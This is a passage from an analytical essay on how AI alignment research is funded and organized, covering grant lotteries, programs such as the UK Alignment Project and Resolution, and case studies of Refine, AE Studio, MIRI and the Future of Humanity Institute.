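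Lotteries would also help alignment funders test whether funding changes what alignment researchers study. There is hardly any causal evidence on this, and a lottery would create a fair comparison between winners and losers. Suppose a program had 41 proposals of similar quality and drew lots for 20 grants. Two years later, it could check how many people in each group were still working on their proposed idea. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 50 percent of winners still working on their idea compared with 10 percent of losers. Several funders would have to combine their results to find smaller effects. No funder is likely to use a lottery for its largest grants, which can each commit many millions of dollars.

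### Programs meant to widen the field

Several current programs aim to support work that the leading companies might neglect. They differ greatly in size and in who decides what to fund.

| Program | Money | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Resolution | Up to $160 million | Coefficient Giving, then Resolution's own leaders |
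| Project Tailwind | From $200,000 to more than $200 million per organization | Coefficient Giving |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | A program director at a UK government agency |
| Foresight Institute grants | Mostly tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each | Foresight and its advisers |

The UK Alignment Project has drawn the widest range of people. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, helped the applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. The grantees come from fields including economics, mathematics and cognitive science.

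About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, where reviewers assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. Feasibility and actionability could count against an idea that nobody has worked out how to test. The project could check this by giving a few rejected but highly original proposals to reviewers from other fields and seeing whether they disagree with the original reviewers.

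Projects from new disciplines can also rely on the field's existing assumptions. One of the 60 projects, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, applies a new optimization method to AI training. The method's behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict and steer. The idea is unusual, but the project tests it on transformers, the type of model that companies already use, so it may depend on future AI being built in a similar way. Another grantee, the nonprofit LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, which avoids more of the failure modes in Dung and Mai's table. But its design relies on two components exchanging their reasoning in ordinary language, which would provide no protection if the words didn't reflect what the system was doing.

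The project found many researchers outside the usual organizations for its first 60 grants. It is too early to say whether any of their approaches work. A useful early measure would be how many grantees are still doing alignment research a year after their grants end.

Funding Resolution, a new nonprofit, is a much more concentrated bet. Its grant could reach $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organization needs. Resolution plans to combine theory with rigorous experiments and to use AI to automate much of the work. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, describes a portfolio of bets that could all fail, but any of which would increase confidence in alignment if it succeeded.

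This kind of grant suits approaches that achieve little with a handful of people, since a whole team can start at once. But the bets share leadership and a funder, and they all rely on AI systems that may have similar blind spots. If the automated theory is subtly wrong in the same way in every bet, running several bets inside one organization may not help. The grant includes a small budget for research elsewhere, which could pay for outsiders to look for such errors.

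The two programs may also be less independent than they look. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at UK AISI when it launched the Alignment Project, and he co-invented debate as an alignment method. His experience is a good reason to trust him with a large grant, but it also means one researcher's view of the problem may have influenced two of the largest efforts to broaden the field.

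Safeguarded AI depends even more on one person's view. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its program directors wide freedom to design a program around an idea of their own. David Dalrymple proposed using AI to build mathematical models of a real system, such as a power grid, along with proofs that an AI controller would keep it within safe limits. Few researchers try to make AI safe by construction, so ARIA is supporting a rare approach that an ordinary committee might never have approved. But if people can't model the important parts of the world accurately enough, the system could be dangerous even if the proofs are correct, and much of the program would fail for that one reason. ARIA could limit the risk by paying a separate team to look for harms that the models leave out. It also supports other approaches by contributing to the Alignment Project.

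The Foresight Institute makes smaller grants in areas that most alignment funders give little attention, including neurotechnology, computer security and cooperation among many AI systems. Small grants are good for finding out whether an idea deserves more work. They are less useful if nobody offers a larger grant afterward, because a promising group may then have to move to a popular topic to keep its staff. Some of this work could still rest on the usual assumptions. For example, a project that uses brain data to train a conventional model might inherit most of that model's failure modes.

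### When the dominant funder chooses the dissenters

*Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving's call for founders, says there are critical problems "that no one owns." A group that succeeds could grow from a first grant of $200,000 to one of more than $200 million without finding another funder.

That could be very good for an unusual approach, but only if Coefficient recognizes its value. Like Tailwind, Open Philanthropy's earlier call, *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025), listed what the funder wanted, in this case 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy put a star next to its favorites and a dagger next to topics for which it would set a high bar, and it encouraged applicants to avoid the dagger topics if they could. This saved people from writing hopeless proposals, but it also gave researchers a reason to describe their work in the funder's terms, or to drop an idea before anyone reviewed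 it.

Coefficient has made it easier for one enthusiastic grantmaker to get a grant approved. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and a $10 million grant for a new mathematics institute took 12 days from the first conversation. This is much like a champion rule, except that all the possible champions work for the same organization.

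OpenAI took a different approach with its grant to the Alignment Project, arguing that outside work matters most if the dominant methods don't scale as expected, and that some of this work should be "uncorrelated." OpenAI paid for about a fifth of the fund, and UK AISI ran the selection. A dominant philanthropic funder could do the same with part of its budget. Five percent of Coefficient's expected AI safety spending in 2026 would be $50 million, more than the Alignment Project's entire fund.

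The people who control such a reserve should be able to make grants that the parent funder thinks are mistaken. If the funder chooses these people itself, it will probably pick critics it already finds reasonable. It could instead ask researchers whose proposals it has rejected to nominate candidates, then draw lots among those who are competent and have no conflict of interest. The people selected should serve fixed terms, so that the funder can't remove them after an embarrassing grant. The funder could still prohibit fraud and dangerous experiments.

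The funder can check whether the reserve changed which projects got funded. Its regular staff could score the same proposals without seeing the outsiders' decisions, and the funder could compare the two sets of choices after the grants have gone out. If the regular staff would have funded nearly all of the same projects, the reserve has only added another layer of review.

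## How an organization can stay different, and when it should stop

A grant can keep an unusual group running, but hiring people, reporting to donors and dealing with its host all expose the group to the isomorphic pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described. The group can resist these pressures through its choices about income, legal form, reviewers, staff and publications, though independence in any of these has drawbacks.

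### What independence costs

Donations let researchers study something that nobody would buy, but only while the donors agree with them. A group that sells a service depends on customers instead, and their deadlines can crowd out research. Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written soon after he had started one, points out that venture capitalists far outnumber donors. But a group that takes venture capital eventually has to make a product. A reserve is the simplest protection. A group with two years of spending in the bank can refuse a grant with bad conditions, though the money it holds back isn't paying for research.

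An organization's legal form partly determines who handles its paperwork. A university gives a new group a respected name and access to students, but also imposes its rules on hiring and spending. A team inside an AI company gets computing power but can lose everything in a reorganization. An independent nonprofit avoids both problems and has to run its own payroll, accounts and board. New groups can delay taking on that work by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives grants on their behalf, but they then depend on the sponsor's rules and reputation.

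Conference reviewers tend to reward answers to questions they already recognize. An unorthodox group can ignore them, but it then loses an easy source of criticism, and alternatives are scarce. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* says that feedback in the field comes mainly from asking other researchers, and that newcomers usually don't know any. A group that asks only its friends will mostly hear what it already believes. It could pay outsiders to read its work, but teaching them an unfamiliar idea would also take time.

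Hiring from outside the usual fellowships is slow for a similar reason. If Birch, the invented nonprofit that proves theorems, hires a mathematician who has never thought about alignment, she may need months to learn why the obvious solutions don't work. Hobbhahn notes that most industries treat such training time as a normal investment, while AI safety groups have been able to hire people who are useful from the first day.

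Publishing often helps a group attract staff and money, but it favors projects that fit into a paper. A group that publishes little has room for slow ideas and keeps dangerous findings private, but outsiders can't spot its mistakes or tell years later whether its approach failed.

### Conventional outside, unusual inside

A group doesn't have to be unusual in every respect. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Following every expectation closely can even interfere with the work, so many organizations keep these structures separate from their core work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. These organizations also discourage close inspection and trust their staff to do the work properly.

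Birch could have an ordinary board, audited accounts and an annual report with the usual headings, while its mathematicians work on theorems that few others care about. This misleads nobody as long as the report describes the theorems accurately.

Decoupling takes time, because someone has to write the reports and sit through the meetings. It protects bad work as well as unusual work, since both benefit when nobody looks closely. A company that publishes a safety policy its engineers ignore is also decoupling. A funder that wants to protect unusual research should therefore relax its expectations about what a group studies, but still examine the research.

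In *To Be Different, or to Be the Same?* (1999), David Deephouse asked how different an organization's core business should be from its competitors'. He followed commercial banks in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area from 1985 to 1992 and measured how far each bank's mix of assets, such as different types of loans, departed from the local market average. Moderately different banks had a higher return on assets than banks very close to the average or very far from it.

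He reasoned that a bank that resembles its neighbors has to compete with them for the same business, while a very unusual bank loses legitimacy, which makes others less willing to deal with it.

Some of this probably applies to nonprofits, which also compete for money and need funders to take them seriously. But the study covers one industry in one city, and Deephouse couldn't assign strategies to banks at random. "Moderate" also meant moderate for those banks, so a research group can't use the result to decide how unusual to be. Because he measured differences in the banks' actual business, the study can't show that looking conventional makes unusual work safer.

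The biggest problem is that Deephouse measured only what was good for each bank. An alignment group might raise the most money with a slight variation on a popular approach, while the field would gain more from a long shot that fails under different conditions than the popular approach does. The study is therefore better evidence that very unusual groups will struggle to find support than that they should become less unusual.

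### Refine: new people from the usual places

Adam Shimi ran Refine in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI company in London. It was a three-month paid fellowship for people who wanted to develop their own conceptual approaches to alignment instead of extending someone else's.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored Refine zero out of five on his original aim of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but neither bet was radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity in building the field, and one wanted more training first.

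The fellowship did better by other standards. Participants published about 25 posts, and every participant said they would highly recommend the program. One commenter who had discussed the program with Shimi thought he was being too harsh, because variations on existing ideas are the most common kind of success even when a program does everything right. The commenter also thought three months was clearly too short.

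Shimi put much of the blame on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, a related community interested in reasoning well, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He thought this gave him no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. This fits the idea that shared networks narrow research, even in a program designed to broaden it. But Refine had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether linguists would have produced more unusual agendas or just needed longer to learn the subject.

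He decided against another cohort, and Refine ended. MATS, the larger training program, was doing well, and he thought his own research into how to tackle alignment was more neglected. He had also begun to doubt Refine's aim, because training people to find new approaches leaves the hardest question to them. Others have tried something similar, and *AFFINE A Retrospective* describes a later retreat for people looking for new ways to frame the alignment problem.

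### AE Studio: paying for research with consulting

AE Studio is a software consultancy that put its profits into brain-computer interfaces before it turned to alignment. It had about 150 staff when it published *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* in December 2023. The post lists ten ideas, including copying the brain's mechanisms for empathy and using brain signals as feedback for training AI. Because client fees covered its costs, the company could start on such ideas without first persuading an alignment funder.

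The post uses a calculation to defend trying many neglected approaches. If each of 100 approaches has an independent 1 percent chance of being crucial, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99 percent.

The post acknowledges that it assumes independence for simplicity, but this assumption greatly affects the result. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all the approaches share a fatal flaw, and that each has a 2 percent chance of being crucial if they don't. Each approach still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 is crucial falls to about 43 percent, and even 1,000 approaches couldn't raise it above 50 percent. The agenda also has far too few staff to test a hundred ideas properly. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time people work on it.

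AE Studio's account of its funding has changed. In September 2025, its alignment team's website called the team "self-funded and independent." AE Studio's current website describes the team as "Independent and grant-funded," but 80,000 Hours' job-board profile *AE Studio* says that commercial AI development pays for the alignment work. The team may draw on both sources of income. If so, it now has to satisfy funders, but it can fall back on commercial income if they lose interest.

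AE Studio is still hiring alignment researchers and looking for government customers. Several US government marketplaces have rated its work "awardable," which makes it eligible for contracts but doesn't mean an agency has bought anything. The company favors alignment methods that also make models more capable, because developers will then have a reason to keep them. That argument is sensible but also convenient for a business that sells AI systems, so the company most needs critics who don't depend on it on this question.

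### MIRI: an organization that outlived its approach

MIRI has changed direction several times. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) recounts that MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it shifted to a new set of ideas that needed more engineering, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default.

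In December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed," meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it shifted its focus to policy and communications. Bourgon, the chief executive, explains that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. A staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best over the medium to long term.

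Savings helped MIRI make this change. Because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it didn't need a fundraiser for six years, and MIRI (2024) still reported just over two years of reserves. MIRI (2025) then set out to raise $6 million, warning that it didn't know how many past funders would support the new work. It received about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. That and the $10 million it expected to have in reserve would cover about 20 months at its projected 2026 spending rate. The shortfall may mean that some donors had wanted to fund research, or just that the target was too ambitious.

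MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. In 2026, it launched a news and analysis service called AI StopWatch and continued to publish policy memos. At the end of 2025, it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. It remains a very unusual organization, but it has mostly left alignment theory, so a funder can no longer count it as mainly a bet on that approach.

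### The Future of Humanity Institute: money it couldn't spend

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future. It began as a three-year project and later hired some of the first academic researchers in technical AI safety.

Sandberg's (2024) insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, includes a good example of decoupling. An early European Union grant paid for work on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI produced the expected "deliverables" and used the project to protect time for the questions its researchers cared about. Some papers existed mainly to fulfill grants, which was a considerable burden for an institute with only three salaried researchers besides its director.

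Money later stopped being the main constraint. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Much of it went unspent because the faculty could process only a limited number of new hires and then froze hiring. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI needed 308 emails to get the money into its account.

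The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy," but he also blames FHI for investing too little in university politics, misjudging how colleagues would take its messages, and failing to manage the change from an informal group to a larger organization. His history draws on the memories of people who worked at FHI, and the faculty might describe the same events very differently.

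FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 and continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The team had shared a host, a culture and many colleagues with the rest of FHI, so its survival suggests that leaving helped. This is weak evidence, because AI governance was also becoming popular and had plenty of funders. Former FHI researchers continue their work at Oxford and elsewhere, and FHI's closing statement says that AI companies, governments and nonprofits now study many of the institute's questions.

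Oxford's name helped FHI's strange topics look respectable when FHI was small, but Oxford's rules became a greater burden as FHI grew. A group considering a similar host could ask for written terms on who approves appointments, how long approval may take, and whether the group can keep its grants if it leaves.

### Unfashionable or refuted?

FHI closed after a dispute with its host, and MIRI dropped its 2017 program because its leaders lost hope. Neither event shows that the ideas were wrong. But an approach doesn't become promising just because people have abandoned it. In the comments on *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, someone replying for AE Studio conceded that "some approaches are neglected for a good reason."

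A rough calculation shows how much abandonment should count against an idea. If 10 percent of unusual approaches are promising, and researchers abandon 90 percent of the bad ones and 40 percent of the promising ones, then an abandoned approach has about a 5 percent chance of being promising, half the original figure. That might still justify a small grant, but it doesn't justify preferring an idea because others have abandoned it.

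When an organization is considering an abandoned approach, it's useful to find out who tried it and why they stopped. If a researcher proved that its central claim was false, there is little reason to try again. If a team ran out of money or needed models that didn't exist yet, the reason may no longer apply. A failed attempt can also rule out just one version of an idea, as when early ulcer researchers blamed the wrong bacteria. Former staff often know which of these happened, and interviewing a few of them would cost much less than repeating the work.

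### Tests agreed in advance

People who have spent years on an approach will find reasons to continue, so it helps to decide what would count as failure before anyone knows the result. A written agreement can state what the group expects to show, by what date, who will judge it, and what happens if the group falls short. For a theory, the test might be to prove a particular claim or find a counterexample. "Make progress on understanding agency" would be a poor test, because almost anything could count as progress.

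The agreement should also specify how many attempts a fair test needs. Refine's score of zero out of five was disappointing, but a program in which each participant has a one in five chance of success would produce that score about a third of the time. Shimi would have needed 29 participants without a success to be 95 percent confident that the true success rate was below one in ten. His observation about who applied was a better reason to change the program than the score.

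Reviewing an approach too often is also risky. If each yearly review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending a good approach, there is a 41 percent chance that one of the first five reviews will end it.

Another option is to make stopping the default. Focused research organizations form around a single scientific project, and Clearer Thinking's *Science is learning from start-ups* (2023) describes them as time-limited even when they succeed. Hobbhahn suggests a smaller version for AI safety, in which two to five people work together for half a year and disband without hard feelings if it doesn't go well. Six months is enough for many experiments but probably too short to develop a new theory.

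### Critics from outside

A group shouldn't choose all its own critics or be judged only by its rivals. It could propose six critics and let the funder pick two, including at least one who has never worked with the group or shared its main funder. The critics need enough paid time to understand the work. Before they read the results, they should write down what would persuade them that the work should continue and what would persuade them that it should stop. If nothing could change a critic's mind, the funder should find someone else.

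Critics should judge an organization's approach separately from how well the organization is run. A funder could help researchers with a good idea leave a badly run group, while the staff of a well-run group with a bad idea could work on something else, as MIRI's staff have.

### Keeping the option to restart

A program that has been closed completely is hard to restart, because the people who understood it will have taken other jobs. A small continuing budget could pay one or two researchers to keep the code working, write down what the group tried, and check once a year whether circumstances have changed.

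Suppose keeping staff ready to restart a closed program costs $300,000 a year, and each year there is a 5 percent chance of a development that makes the approach worth reviving. The budget is then worthwhile if having those people ready would be worth more than $6 million when that happens. When the group closes the program, it should list the developments that would justify a restart. Otherwise, the remaining staff may treat any news as a reason to expand. If a good written record would let newcomers restart the work almost as quickly, the funder should pay only for the record.

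### How this could have worked at MIRI

MIRI could have set such terms for its new research in 2017. It might have required its researchers to correctly predict, by the end of 2020, some behavior of trained AI systems that other theories got wrong. It might also have required a result that a researcher elsewhere could build on. The critics could have been a theorist with no ties to MIRI and an engineer who trained large models. They would have needed confidentiality agreements, because MIRI kept most of the results private.

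If the program had failed both tests, the critics could have published a short verdict on whether its ideas were wrong, unfinished or too slow. Soares's verdict, as quoted by Bourgon, is about how much hope he and Yudkowsky had left. That is a good reason for them to change jobs, but others can't use it to decide whether to try the same ideas. Without a clearer explanation, people could easily conclude that all similar theory was hopeless, as one commenter on Wentworth's post thought many had.

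If the ideas were only unfinished or too slow, a small continuing budget would have made sense. Five percent of MIRI's projected 2026 spending would be about $400,000, perhaps enough for two researchers. MIRI still supports some technical work that may already serve this purpose, but its published budget doesn't show how much it spends on that work.

One sensible condition for a restart would have been that AI systems could do original mathematics, since that might greatly speed up slow theoretical work. That condition now looks close to being met. A 2026 MIRI memo discusses an internal OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help. The critics would then meet again, but they might still decide against a restart. The same progress could leave less time to use the results, and lack of time was already MIRI's main worry about technical research. The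 critics would also have to ask whether the original program had struggled to prove its claims or to work out which claims were worth proving, because a machine that settles conjectures helps much more with the first problem than the second.
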